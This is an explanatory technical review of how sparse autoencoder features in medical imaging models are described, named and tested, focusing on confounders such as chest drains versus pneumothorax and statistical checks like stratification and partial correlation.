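*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* shows what SAE features look like when the data contain little disease. The researchers used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans, a collection that excludes pathological cases. They trained SAEs on embeddings from BiomedParse, a model pretrained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose model.

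One hundred features were selected from each model using a score that is higher when a feature's top images all show the same few organs. MedGemma, a medical model that accepts images and text, then wrote a description of each feature based on five varied images from its top 20 and metadata about the type of scan, its orientation, the anatomy and the patient. A separate run of MedGemma received the same images and five descriptions, one written for that feature and four written for others. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 on average for random guessing.

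A description can pass this test without identifying what the feature responds to. The judge had the same five images as the describer, so a description of some accidental property of those images could win. The distractors came from randomly chosen features, and many probably described a different organ or type of scan. "Axial CT of the abdomen" would easily beat "coronal MRI of the knee", even if the feature responded to a contrast agent. Distractors that share the organ, orientation and type of scan would make the test much more informative.

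The descriptions covered the type of scan, its orientation, the anatomy and patient demographics. The collection excluded disease and the selection score favoured anatomy, so this result doesn't show that SAEs overlook disease. It does suggest that many features of a medical SAE will respond to the listed confounders. The researchers also searched for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient by matching the query to feature descriptions. The search retrieved the right kind of scan with DINOv3's features, but images of the chest with BiomedParse's. Matching the patient's age remained an open problem.

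They also trained SAEs on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, a control worth copying. These SAEs explained up to 91.5% of the variance in its embeddings, yet classifiers that used their features to identify anatomy reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.907 for classifiers that used the trained model's full embeddings.

### Descriptions written from text alone

The studies of SAE-Rad and the CT and MRI models report no detection scores. The best source for a near-complete set of scores is *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, by Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025). They studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report from up to three images and text such as the reason for the examination and the previous report. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations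 of individual tokens, which are word fragments or pieces of an image, at layer 15 of the model's 32-layer language model. Each image supplies 1,369 tokens, but they kept only the last one, so almost all of the data came from text.

GPT-4o, which wrote the descriptions, also worked from text alone, with a placeholder for each image. The team withheld the images because other researchers had questioned how reliably such general-purpose models interpret radiographs. For each feature, GPT-4o received 25 excerpts that did not activate it and 25 from the top tenth of its activations. The team then scored the description on 200 other excerpts, drawing the active ones from the top fifth.

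Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the descriptions tended to be too broad. Two problems may have lowered the scores. The team had accidentally reversed a setting that determines the order in which the SAE learns coarse and fine features, and thought this had slightly reduced interpretability. The describer also had no images, so it couldn't recognise purely visual patterns. However, adding the radiologist's findings to each excerpt did not produce more features with good scores.

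The features with high scores include ones described as responding to an abnormal aorta, the placement or removal of chest drains, and the use of the word "however". Another, with an F1 of 0.86, is described as responding to changes after a drain's removal, "particularly pneumothorax assessment". This description combines a treatment with a disease, and the two also occur together in the images. The score shows that the description fits the text around the active tokens, but not that the feature responds to a drain or a pneumothorax in the image.

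Even a very high score can mislead for rare features. A feature for a raised half of the diaphragm had an F1 of 0.97 but was active in only 159 of 500,000 samples. If its description wrongly matched 1% of the inactive samples, the full data would contain about 5,000 false matches, far more than the number of active samples. In a test with 100 inactive samples, the same error rate would produce about one false match and hardly change the score.

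### Steering MAIRA-2 by its descriptions

Bouzid and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions predicted what the features do. They chose 67 features, mostly with high scores, and steered MAIRA-2 with each in turn on 7,906 examinations, adding ten times the feature's direction to the activations at every token. GPT-4o compared each steered report with the original and rated both on-target changes, which concerned the feature's description, and off-target changes, which covered everything else.

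Off-target changes were more common. No feature produced purely on-target changes in more than 11.3% of reports, and about 35% of reports did not change. The feature for pleural effusion was one of the better ones, with both on-target and off-target changes in 27.4% of reports. In one example, it added an effusion as described, but also atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), which often accompanies an effusion.

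One feature had the description "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery", with an F1 of 0.86. The original report said there was no pneumothorax. The steered report added a small pneumothorax on the right and an effusion on the left, but it didn't mention a telephone call. Radiologists telephone colleagues about urgent findings, which can include a pneumothorax. The feature may therefore respond to urgent findings, even though its description covers only the sentence that tends to follow them.

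Another possibility is that such strong steering simply disrupts the report. Steering a feature for scoliosis (a curved spine), which had an F1 of 0.90, added signs of the lung disease sarcoidosis and wires from heart surgery, neither of which has an obvious connection to scoliosis. For both features, more than half of the reports had off-target changes and almost none had on-target ones. Either way, the descriptions did not predict the features' effects well.

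Steering can work better when researchers choose features by their measured effects. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) removed candidate features one at a time from models that write radiology reports and counted the errors in the resulting reports. They then suppressed the features whose removal had reduced errors and amplified those whose removal had increased them. This method didn't depend on having a correct description of any feature. A combined measure of report quality rose by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% in three models, though these results aren't directly comparable with those of the MAIRA-2 study, which used different models and measures.

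### Choosing better examples

Many wrong descriptions come from the examples that the describer receives. The images that activate a feature most strongly can be unusual. For example, Meissen and colleagues note that a pathology feature for pale staining may be most active on empty slides. They compared several ways of choosing images for the describer. On slides of head and neck cancer, the average F1 was 0.699 when they sampled from all active images above the 40th percentile of activation, and 0.636 when they used only the most active ones. On computer-generated faces, which contain fewer oddities, strongly active images worked better.

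For a feature that seems to respond to pneumothorax, the most active images might all show large, drained cases. Moderately active images would show whether it also responds to small, undrained ones, and the scoring has to include these images too. Bouzid and colleagues found that examples from the top tenth worked slightly better than examples from the whole range, but their score used only the top fifth, which probably favoured the top-tenth examples. Using more examples also helps, and on the cancer slides, going from one active image to 24 raised the average F1 from 0.643 to 0.681.

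The inactive images matter just as much. Meissen and colleagues tested their method on directions they had trained to detect known properties of the faces. With random inactive images, the describer's label for the dark hair direction was "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Many of the people without dark hair may have worn hats, in which case the examples fitted both dark hair and uncovered hair. Hard negatives, which are inactive images that share the suspected confounder, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. Bouzid and colleagues also suggest hard negatives as an improvement.

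Finding hard negatives automatically is difficult. Meissen and colleagues took the embedding of an active image, shifted it until the feature's activation was low, and looked for the real image with the closest embedding. On the cancer slides, descriptions based on these images scored 0.634 to 0.641, while those based on random ones scored 0.684. They suspect that few real images differ in only one respect. The score may also undervalue hard negatives, because it tests descriptions on ordinary inactive images, where excluding a confounder does little to raise the score.

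An auditor with labelled confounders can choose hard negatives directly. If a feature is active in patients who have both a pneumothorax and a drain, the most useful inactive images come from patients who have only one of the two. The auditor should use these images both to write the description and to score it.

Accompanying text can also mislead the describer. SAE-Rad's describer received only reports, and a radiologist has little reason to mention a piercing or an inverted image. A describer with metadata can write "axial CT of an elderly patient" without using the images. In some systems the text also influences the features themselves. Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained the features in *CXR-LanIC* on radiographs combined with the matching reports, so a feature might respond to a radiologist's wording. They plan to give the describer excerpts from the reports as well, and to have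 radiologists check the explanations.

The remedy is to have the describer work from images alone and to compare its descriptions with the reports afterwards. For patch-level features, the describer can also receive the activation maps. Fel and colleagues use a language model to rate features as evidence of disease or as spurious, and they instruct it to "Judge only what the overlay marks."

### Counterfactual pairs

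If real images that differ in only one respect are too rare, a generative model can make synthetic ones. Meissen and colleagues start with the embedding of a real image and shift it along the feature's direction, once to a high activation and once to a low one. Their diffusion model, ConceptDecoder, then generates an image from each shifted embedding. Ideally, the two images differ only in what the feature responds to, and the describer has to name that difference.

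| Inactive examples | Faces | Cancer slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.678 | 0.673 |
| Random real images | 0.659 | 0.684 | 0.696 |
| Counterfactual pairs | 0.672 | 0.605 | 0.652 |

The pairs improved the average F1 slightly for faces but lowered it for cancer slides and satellite images. Meissen and colleagues explain that a generator can add or remove glasses without changing the rest of a face. Many pathology features concern the whole image, such as how densely the cells are packed, and it isn't clear what the same image would look like without that property.

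A chest drain is more like a pair of glasses than like dense tissue, so counterfactual pairs might well help with drains. Some encouraging evidence comes from SAE-Rad, in which Abdulaal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on chest radiographs and used it to add and remove a pacemaker and an enlarged heart by changing one feature at a time. However, they used the images to check existing descriptions, not to write new ones, and showed only these two features.

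The generator can introduce its own confounder. In ordinary radiographs, drains mostly appear with the conditions they treat, so a generator trained on these images may produce both when the feature encodes only one. If a high-activation image shows both a drain and a pneumothorax, the auditor still needs radiographs of real patients who have only one of them to find out which activates the feature.

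## Naming features from a fixed list of medical terms

Free-text descriptions are hard to count and compare because two descriptions of the same finding may share no words. Many researchers therefore choose each feature's name from a fixed list of terms, called a vocabulary. A program can do this for thousands of features in seconds without anyone looking at an image, but it can only assign terms that are on the list.

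### How the matching works

The method relies on a model of the CLIP type, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Training brings the embedding of an image close to the embedding of its matching text, so both kinds of embedding share one space. A feature's column in the SAE decoder is a direction in that space too. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Discover-then-Name*, proposed comparing the two directly. With w for the feature's decoder column and e(t) for the text embedding of term t,

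similarity(t) = w · e(t) / (‖w‖ ‖e(t)‖)

name = the term with the highest similarity

The score is the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder column and a word's embedding, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The decoder column is what the SAE would rebuild (apart from any offset) if only that feature were active, so if the feature stands for sunglasses, its column should resemble the embedding of the word "sunglasses". Rao and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words as their list, and many of the names fitted well on everyday photographs.

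Some term always has the highest similarity, so every feature gets a name, even if nothing on the list fits. Longer lists also produce higher top similarities by chance. If an embedding has 512 numbers, as in MedCLIP, and a feature's direction is random, its similarities to unrelated terms have a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The best of 100 terms would score about 0.11 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 0.17. Real text embeddings cluster together, so the figures will differ, but a similarity is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give on the same list.

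The matching also ignores which images activate the feature. The encoder row determines when a feature is active, while the name depends only on the decoder column, and the two can point in different directions. This does leave all the images available for testing the name.

### A drain feature on a list without drains

In this invented example, a feature of a chest X-ray model is active whenever a chest drain is visible, whether or not the patient has a pneumothorax. The auditor's first list contains four diseases and findings. A second list adds devices and acquisition terms, which describe how staff took the image.

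| Term | Similarity | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.34 | Yes | Yes |
| Pleural effusion | 0.29 | Yes | Yes |
| Atelectasis | 0.21 | Yes | Yes |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| Chest drain | 0.47 | No | Yes |
| Bedside radiograph | 0.26 | No | Yes |
| Pacemaker | 0.15 | No | Yes |

The feature's name is "pneumothorax" with the first list and "chest drain" with the second, although the model and the feature are the same. The wrong name, "pneumothorax", has a similarity well above chance because reports that mention a drain often mention a pneumothorax too, so the text encoder has learned to place the terms near each other. The runner-up, "pleural effusion", is a weak hint that the name is wrong, since doctors also treat pleural effusion with drains.

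Adding the right term to the list doesn't always help. If the text encoder represented "chest drain" poorly, its similarity might be only 0.30, and the method would still name the feature "pneumothorax". The embedding of "pneumothorax" may also point partly towards drains. Naming by similarity relies on the same match between images and phrases as the classifiers that Sourget and colleagues tested. Most of those classifiers did better on cases with a chest drain, so naming by similarity can inherit the same shortcut.

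When a term is missing, the auditor should add it to the list rather than rename the feature by hand. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a neuron that seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, for which the list had no terms. The researchers added the terms and ran the matching again. An added term replaces the old one only if it fits the neuron's activations better, which stops users from imposing a name just because they expect it.

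### Other ways in which names go wrong

A name can refer to the wrong organ or type of scan when none of the model's features is specific enough for the right name. This is why the search for abdominal CT scans in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* failed with BiomedParse. None of BiomedParse's features responded only to abdominal CT, so the program picked features that mixed CT with MRI, and changing the list of terms would not have fixed this. DINOv3 had three features specific to abdominal CT.

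Terms can also be too coarse. Rao and colleagues found two features named "bridges", one for arch bridges and the other for suspension bridges. When they added a term for each type to the list, the features got the correct names. When they instead removed "bridge", the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a well-known bridge of each type. Similarly, a medical list that includes "opacity" but not its causes would give the same name to features for different causes. If the list lacks "chest drain", a feature for chest drains can be named after something that accompanies them.

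Fine-grained features cause trouble even if the right term is available. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained an SAE whose early features learn general concepts and whose later ones add detail. The usual matching worked for the general features but failed for the detailed ones. A feature that adds "leatherback" to "turtle" may have a decoder column that resembles neither term. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore look for parents, which are features that are nearly always active when the detailed one is. They add the parents' columns and the decoder's offset b to the feature's own column before matching:

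name = the term closest to (sum of parents' columns + w + b)

This could mislead an audit. If a pneumothorax feature were active in most patches that contain a drain, it could count as a parent of the drain feature and shift the drain feature's name towards "pneumothorax". Wittenmayer and colleagues guard against accidental links by requiring the two features to be active in the same patch, which keeps a cow feature separate from a feature for the field around it. This helps less with drains, because they lie in the same space as the air of a pneumothorax.

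How well a model distinguishes general terms from specific ones is a separate problem. *Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies* (2026) tested several models on chest radiographs and compared their errors with medical taxonomies, which arrange findings from general to specific. The models scored high on ordinary accuracy but still made serious errors that crossed from one branch of the taxonomy to another. A good classification score is therefore weak evidence that a model's text embeddings will produce sensible names.

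Some terms, such as "chronic" or "postoperative," have no visible counterpart. They may describe a patient's history correctly without identifying what activates the feature. Rao and colleagues note that concepts proposed by language models are often non-visual. An auditor can remove such terms or keep them separate from terms for things a reader can point to.

Other terms describe things that a specialist can see in an image but the model cannot recognize. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) report in *DDxBasis* that MedSigLIP, a medical model that matches images with text, could recognize only 4 of 30 terms for the appearance of bone-marrow cells. The other 26 would produce arbitrary names even in a perfect list. The remedy is to test each term on images where experts have already labelled it, and to drop the terms that fail.

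### MedConcept: a name for every unit

In *MEDCONCEPT*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to abdominal CT. They used Merlin, a model trained on three-dimensional CT scans and text, which produces one embedding for each whole scan. They built their list from anatomical and pathological terms in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large public database of medical vocabulary, then used ChatGPT to add synonyms and related terms.

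They trained a separate SAE for each of two collections and gave every unit the term closest to its decoder column. They set no minimum similarity, so a unit got a name even if the match was poor. The number of units equaled the number of terms, but two units could still get the same term.

To check the names, the researchers gave MedGemma the radiologist's report for each scan and the names of the most active units. MedGemma classified each name as aligned (the report supports it), unaligned (the report contradicts or doesn't support it) or uncertain. Each scan gets three scores, which are the shares of its names in each class.

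| Collection | Scans | Median aligned, top 25 names | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin Plus | 25,494 | About 0.30–0.35 | Uncertain mostly below 0.1 |
| AbdomenAtlas 3.0 | 9,262 | Below 0.1 | Unaligned above 0.8 |

Even in the better collection, the reports typically supported only about a third of the names. Using the top 35 names instead of the top 25 lowered the aligned share somewhat in Merlin Plus, which suggests that the most active units have better names. Changing the randomness of MedGemma's answers made almost no difference, so the scores are repeatable, but MedGemma could still be making the same mistakes each time.

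Haque and colleagues attribute the poor result on AbdomenAtlas mainly to its reports, which they think contain less detail or follow a different style. Radiologists leave out many normal and minor findings, and a correct name for one of these counts as unaligned. This is a reasonable explanation, but bad names would produce the same scores. If q is the share of names that are true of the scan, and m is the share of true names that the report mentions, then roughly

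aligned share = q × m

The following values are invented to match the reported scores:

| Explanation | Merlin Plus | AbdomenAtlas 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality of names, sparser reports | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Same detail in reports, worse names | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

Sparse reports could explain the whole drop only if the AbdomenAtlas reports mentioned about a quarter as much of what the units detect as the reports in the other collection do. Anyone with both collections could check this by counting the findings in each report. It would also help to split the unaligned class into names that the report contradicts and names that it omits. If a report rules out a tumour, that is evidence against the name "tumour", but leaving out the spleen is no evidence against "spleen".

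A better test would use annotations on the scans instead of the reports. AbdomenAtlas has tumours marked voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel), and Merlin Plus has outlines of the anatomy. If units with tumour names were active mainly in scans with marked tumours, sparse reports would be the more likely explanation. If they were just as active in scans without tumours, the names would be wrong. Haque and colleagues used only the reports for scoring, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

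There are other possible causes. If Merlin Plus comes from the same source as Merlin's training data, as its name suggests, the model's text and image embeddings may match better on Merlin Plus. The SAE for AbdomenAtlas was also trained on far fewer scans, which came from 17 datasets. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that their names inherit any mismatch between text and images in the underlying model, and they list the vocabulary's coverage as a limitation. On this evidence, MedConcept's names are suggestions to test, and the ones for AbdomenAtlas are weak.

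### Why MedSAE dropped the list

*MedSAE* considered the same method for MedCLIP but rejected it because a robust medical vocabulary was difficult to construct. Instead, the paper gave MedGemma the images that most strongly activated each unit and asked what they had in common. The answer could be a disease, a device, the patient's position or a flaw in the image. The paper then tested each name by measuring MedGemma's accuracy on a detection task, where guessing would give 50%.

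Twenty-one different names reached at least 70%, and the best reached 82%. One, at 73%, was "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place" (subcutaneous emphysema is air under the skin). A list of diseases would have reduced this name to "pneumothorax" and left the tubes out of the audit. Four of the 21 names mention lines, tubes or cardiac devices. But the names don't show which part of each description activates the unit.

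When the researchers shuffled the names among the units as a control, accuracy fell, so some names carry real information. The comparison with MedCLIP's raw embedding is less convincing than it looks, because the embedding has only 512 numbers, while the SAE has 8,192 units. Only two of the raw numbers had names with accuracy above 70%. If the researchers tested every number and unit, that is 0.4% of the numbers, compared with about 0.3% of the units, although the SAE count leaves out duplicate names.

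Letting a program write names in free text doesn't solve the problem of forced names either. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) shows a neuron with no clear meaning that received the generic name "patterned items". In another case, the common element was probably animal ears, but the name left out the ears and added "resting". Such a program needs the option to answer "no common feature" just as much as one that picks names from a list.

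### One finding, many features

Both approaches usually give each feature one name and treat it as a separate concept. But an SAE can split a finding across many features, each active in only some of the cases. *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* (2026) measures this with the Concept Fragmentation Score, the effective number of features that each clinical concept uses. An effective number gives less weight to features that contribute little. In one common version, with p for each feature's share of the total,

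effective number = 1 / (sum of p²)

Four features with equal shares give 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 1.9.

On held-out radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection with reports, an SAE that linked features one by one to a medical hierarchy had a fragmentation score of 76.9. The researchers' own method, HARP, lowered the score to 22.3 without making the rebuilt embeddings worse. HARP extracts UMLS terms from each report and trains the image's features as a group to match them, in a curved space that suits branching hierarchies. The curved space wasn't enough by itself, since applying it to individual features made fragmentation worse. HARP's SAE, trained on MIMIC-CXR, also lowered the score on three other collections.

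An effective number of 22 is still large for an auditor hoping to find a single pneumothorax feature. HARP also uses reports to train its features, so if the reports mention drains and pneumothoraces together, the training favors features that keep them together. Less fragmentation makes features easier to inspect but doesn't show that they separate a disease from its confounders.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied fragmentation with labels for bird photographs and everyday scenes. For each labelled concept, they picked the feature that matched it best, removed the images that feature covered, and picked the best feature for the remaining images. They repeated this until the combined F1 stopped rising, using up to three features in the main tests. The combination counted as active if any of its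 features was active.

Suppose 100 radiographs show a pneumothorax. One feature is active for 50 of them and for 5 images without a pneumothorax. A second is active for 40 of the remaining cases and for 5 different images without one. The first feature alone has an F1 of 0.65, and the two together have an F1 of 0.90. An auditor who looked only for single features would conclude that the model represents pneumothorax poorly.

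Combinations of features matched the labels better than single features for every type of SAE that Klotz and colleagues tested. They still fell well short of linear probes on the full embeddings, so the features captured only part of the available information. Larger SAEs also get better matches by chance because they have more features to choose from, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Some popular measures of interpretability gave trained and untrained SAEs nearly the same scores, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score.

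A good match can still come from a confounder, so they also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's breast is plain or spotted. The matched features should switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. Among top-k SAEs, a common type, larger ones matched the bird labels better up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a small size and then dropped sharply. Many of the extra matches were apparently to things that accompany the attribute.

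Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size. Their largest had 4,096 features, while the medical SAEs in *SCALE*, *MedSAE* and SAE-Rad have between 8,192 and 49,152. The best size may well differ for medical images, but their advice still seems relevant. When an auditor searches thousands of features for combinations that match "pneumothorax", the search can easily include a chest drain feature because it raises the F1 score.

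### Checking features against gene expression

Reports and captions share many of the associations that an auditor wants to test. Pathology offers a more independent check, because a laboratory can measure which genes are active at each spot on the same piece of tissue. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (November 2026), Vilars, Trinh and colleagues used these measurements to test eight pathology foundation models and three models trained on natural images.

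The researchers defined 52 cell identities by marker genes from the literature, such as MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 for plasma cells. A pathologist reviewed the resulting maps of where each identity occurs. The researchers trained an SAE on each model's embeddings of tissue patches, without using gene data, and sorted its features into 3,000 groups by the similarity of their decoder columns. They then compared the locations where each group was active to the gene maps, on 27 tissue sections from 13 organs.

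Correlation alone isn't enough, because different immune cells often gather in the same places. Let r(g, s) be the correlation between feature group g and cell identity s. If the group follows only s, its correlation with another identity s′ should be about r(s, s′) × r(g, s). Any correlation above that counts as an impurity:

excess for s′ = max(0, r(g, s′) − r(s, s′) × r(g, s))

quality = r(g, s) − 3 × (root mean square of the excesses)

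Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, and plasma cells have a correlation of 0.5 with B cells. The group's expected correlation with B cells is 0.3. If the measured value is 0.5, the excess is 0.2. If three other identities have no excess, the root mean square of the four excesses is 0.1, and the quality falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

Without this penalty, the best matches for the 52 identities came from only 34 to 43 different groups, so several cell types shared a group. The penalty raised the number of groups to between 46 and 51. Matching features to a list of medical names needs the same penalty, since a feature that fits "pneumothorax" may fit "chest drain" or "bedside radiograph" just as well.

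The pathology models had average scores of 0.299 to 0.371, compared with 0.214 to 0.232 for the natural-image models. These scores are modest, even allowing for the penalty. The models' ranking hardly changed with different SAE settings, and it mostly agreed with the ranking from supervised probes trained to predict the gene maps. On the 27 identities that allowed a comparison, the groups correlated less strongly with the gene maps than the probes did, averaging 0.21 to 0.37 against 0.33 to 0.54.

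Results for single cell types are more useful to an auditor. In one section of pancreas, a feature group in the model Virchow followed the scattered islets of hormone-producing cells, with a correlation of 0.67. The best group in another pathology model, CHIEF, had a correlation of −0.27 there. For mast cells and three other cell types, no model had a matching group, and the pathology models' average correlations were 0.02 to 0.04. An auditor can see from these low correlations that the match failed, whereas a program that picked the closest name would still have labelled some feature "mast cell".

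The benchmark also has a fixed list, of 52 cell identities. Thirty-one are immune cells, because the gene panels cover these best. Fibroblasts and liver cells are missing because no panel included their main markers. Each patch is 120 micrometres wide and can contain many kinds of cell, so some confusion between neighbouring cells will remain. Gene maps also don't directly test whether a group responds to the stain or scanner. Where the researchers pool several sections, a group that responds to one laboratory's stain could correlate somewhat more with a cell type if that type is also more common in that laboratory's section.

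Radiology has no gene map, but a CT scan taken shortly after a chest radiograph could serve a similar purpose. It would show a small pneumothorax or effusion whether or not the radiograph's report mentions it.

### Safeguards for a list of names

The list should contain the confounders the auditor has already identified, including devices, projection, image quality and site markers. Huang and colleagues tested this with a planted confounder, a green dot drawn on most melanoma images and a few others. They trained a classifier on the images and grouped its internal concepts into a few axes. One axis captured most of the dot's influence, and MedSigLIP ranked "a green dot" above all the clinical terms as the name for the dot's end of that axis. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which term to include.

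They also choose names more strictly than by taking the closest term. They compare images from the two ends of an axis within each diagnosis, so that the name doesn't simply repeat the diagnosis, and ask which terms fit one end better. They keep a term only if the difference is statistically significant and appears again in validation images. They run the same test on the images' acquisition data. One axis of their chest model mainly tracked projection, the direction in which the image was taken. When they compared only images taken from back to front, the axis's name changed to "hyperinflation" (overexpanded lungs). An auditor could hold age fixed in the same way.

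Including decoys, terms that can't be correct, in the list helps to estimate how many features get arbitrary names. For chest radiographs, the decoys might be findings in the knee. If 200 of 1,000 terms are decoys and 60 of 1,000 features receive one, then about 300 features probably have arbitrary names, of which 240 look like ordinary chest terms. This assumes that a poorly matched feature is as likely to receive a decoy as any other term. Decoys unrelated to medicine, such as "suspension bridge", would match fewer features, so the estimate would be too low.

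If the program requires a minimum similarity, it can leave a feature unnamed when no term on the list matches well enough. In a user study by Rao and colleagues, features with a low similarity to their names had less consistent images, and the names were less accurate. They applied a threshold in one of their tests. An auditor can set a threshold by matching random directions against the same list and accepting only similarities that random directions rarely reach. This removes meaningless names, but it wouldn't have caught the drain feature called "pneumothorax", because its similarity to that name was high and not due to chance.

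Shuffling the names among features shows how much of a score comes from names that would fit almost any image. Wittenmayer and colleagues found that their names did clearly better than random ones, both when measured against names written by people and when a language model checked whether each concept was in the image. Random names are as easy to beat as random distractors, so a harder control shuffles names only among features for the same organ and type of scan.

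The remaining names should predict activations on new images, which detection F1 can measure. The test must include both images that fit the name and images that don't. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) points out that researchers often check whether a neuron responds to the first kind but neglect how often it responds to the second. Testing only images that fit the name can still eliminate some names. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two plausible names for one neuron, both based on images that strongly activated it. The activation rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and only 0.26 for the other name, which described small round whiskers.

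Clinicians should then review the names without knowing where they came from. One reviewer could look at new images that do and don't activate the feature, matched for drains and projection, and write a name or "nothing in common". Another could compare that answer with the program's name and a few shuffled names, without knowing which is which. Huang and colleagues list the lack of blinded review as a limitation, and the *MedSAE* researchers also call for medical experts to validate the feature names. People can't see some signals, such as the field strength in *SpurBreast*, so names for those signals have to be tested against the scanner's records.

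## Testing whether a feature tracks the disease or the confounder

An auditor tests what a named feature tracks by comparing patients who differ in the disease but not in the confounder, or vice versa.

### Stratification

The simplest method is stratification, which means splitting patients by the confounder and comparing sick with healthy patients within each group. Suppose 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax and 1,000 don't, and a chest drain is visible in 75% of those with a pneumothorax and 25% of those without. Suppose also that a feature is active on 80% of images with a drain and 10% of images without one, whatever the diagnosis.

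| Images that activate the feature | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 600 of 750 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Without a drain | 25 of 250 (10%) | 75 of 750 (10%) |
| All patients | 625 of 1,000 (62.5%) | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) |

Over all patients, the feature looks like a fair sign of pneumothorax, with a gap of 35 percentage points between patients with and without the condition. That gap vanishes when patients with drains and patients without them are compared separately. The feature tracks drains, since patients with the same diagnosis show a 70-point gap between those with and without a drain.

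The drained and undrained groups are worth looking at separately before averaging them. Another feature might be active on 90% of drained patients with a pneumothorax, 60% of drained patients without one, and 10% of everyone else. The gap is 30 points among drained patients and zero among undrained patients, so the feature responds to pneumothorax only in patients who already have a drain and is useless for finding new cases. The average gap of 15 points would make it look like a weak pneumothorax feature across both groups.

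Stratification requires enough patients in every group, and the number of groups multiplies with each added variable. Two drain groups, three projections and four scanners make 24 groups. Ten-year age bands also don't fully control for age, because the sick patients in each band will still tend to be older than the healthy ones.

### Partial correlation

For a confounder such as age, the usual alternative is partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two things would correlate if the confounder were constant. With f for the feature's activation, d for the diagnosis and a for age,

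r(f, d | a) = [r(f, d) − r(f, a) × r(d, a)] / [√(1 − r(f, a)²) × √(1 − r(d, a)²)]

Suppose the feature correlates at 0.40 with the diagnosis and 0.60 with age, and the diagnosis correlates at 0.50 with age. Age alone would produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 between the feature and the diagnosis, which leaves 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 in the numerator. The denominator is 0.80 × 0.87, or about 0.69, so the partial correlation is about 0.14. After adjusting for age, the feature still has some association with the disease, but a much weaker one.

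Researchers often replace the values with their ranks (a Spearman correlation) so that a few extreme activations don't dominate. But *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) shows that the partial Spearman correlation can still give too many false positives. This happened in simulations where the true partial association was zero, even when the data departed only slightly from a bell curve or a straight-line relationship. SAE activations depart much further because most are zero and a few are large.

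Spisak instead proposes two shuffling tests. He designed them for a model's predictions, but one could use a feature's activations instead. The partial confounder test checks whether the predictions depend on the confounder beyond what the diagnosis explains. It shuffles the confounder's values among patients many times while preserving their relationship to the diagnosis. For example, most of the drain labels would stay with pneumothorax patients. If the real labels fit the predictions better than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the predictions depend on drains beyond what the diagnosis explains. The full confounder test swaps the confounder and the diagnosis, checking whether the predictions still carry information about the diagnosis once the confounder is known.

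The drain feature in the table would be positive on the partial test and negative on the full test. A clean pneumothorax feature would show the reverse, and a feature that responds to both the drain and the pneumothorax would be positive on both tests. The results also depend on sample size. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 people, the partial test detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when that confounder contributed about 4% of the variance in the predictions. With 50 people, the test could miss a confounder three times that size about half the time.

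Spisak also applied the partial test to models that predict autism from brain connectivity in ABIDE, a dataset from many imaging centres. The centre explained only 1.9% of the variance in the diagnosis but 16.9% of the variance in the predictions. ComBat, a standard method for harmonising data across centres, reduced the 16.9% to 5%, but the test still found significant bias. Harmonised data therefore still need testing.

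Linear adjustment can similarly miss nonlinear information about a confounder. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed from each embedding everything a linear model could predict from a patient's sex or race. A small neural network could still predict sex from what remained with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. Partial correlation can likewise miss a curved relationship between a single feature and age.

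### Testing many features at once

An auditor who tests 1,000 features unrelated to the disease at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 will find about 50 "disease features" by chance. The common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at position i with a limit of 0.05 × i / m, where m is the number of tests. It accepts every result up to the last one that is at or below its limit.

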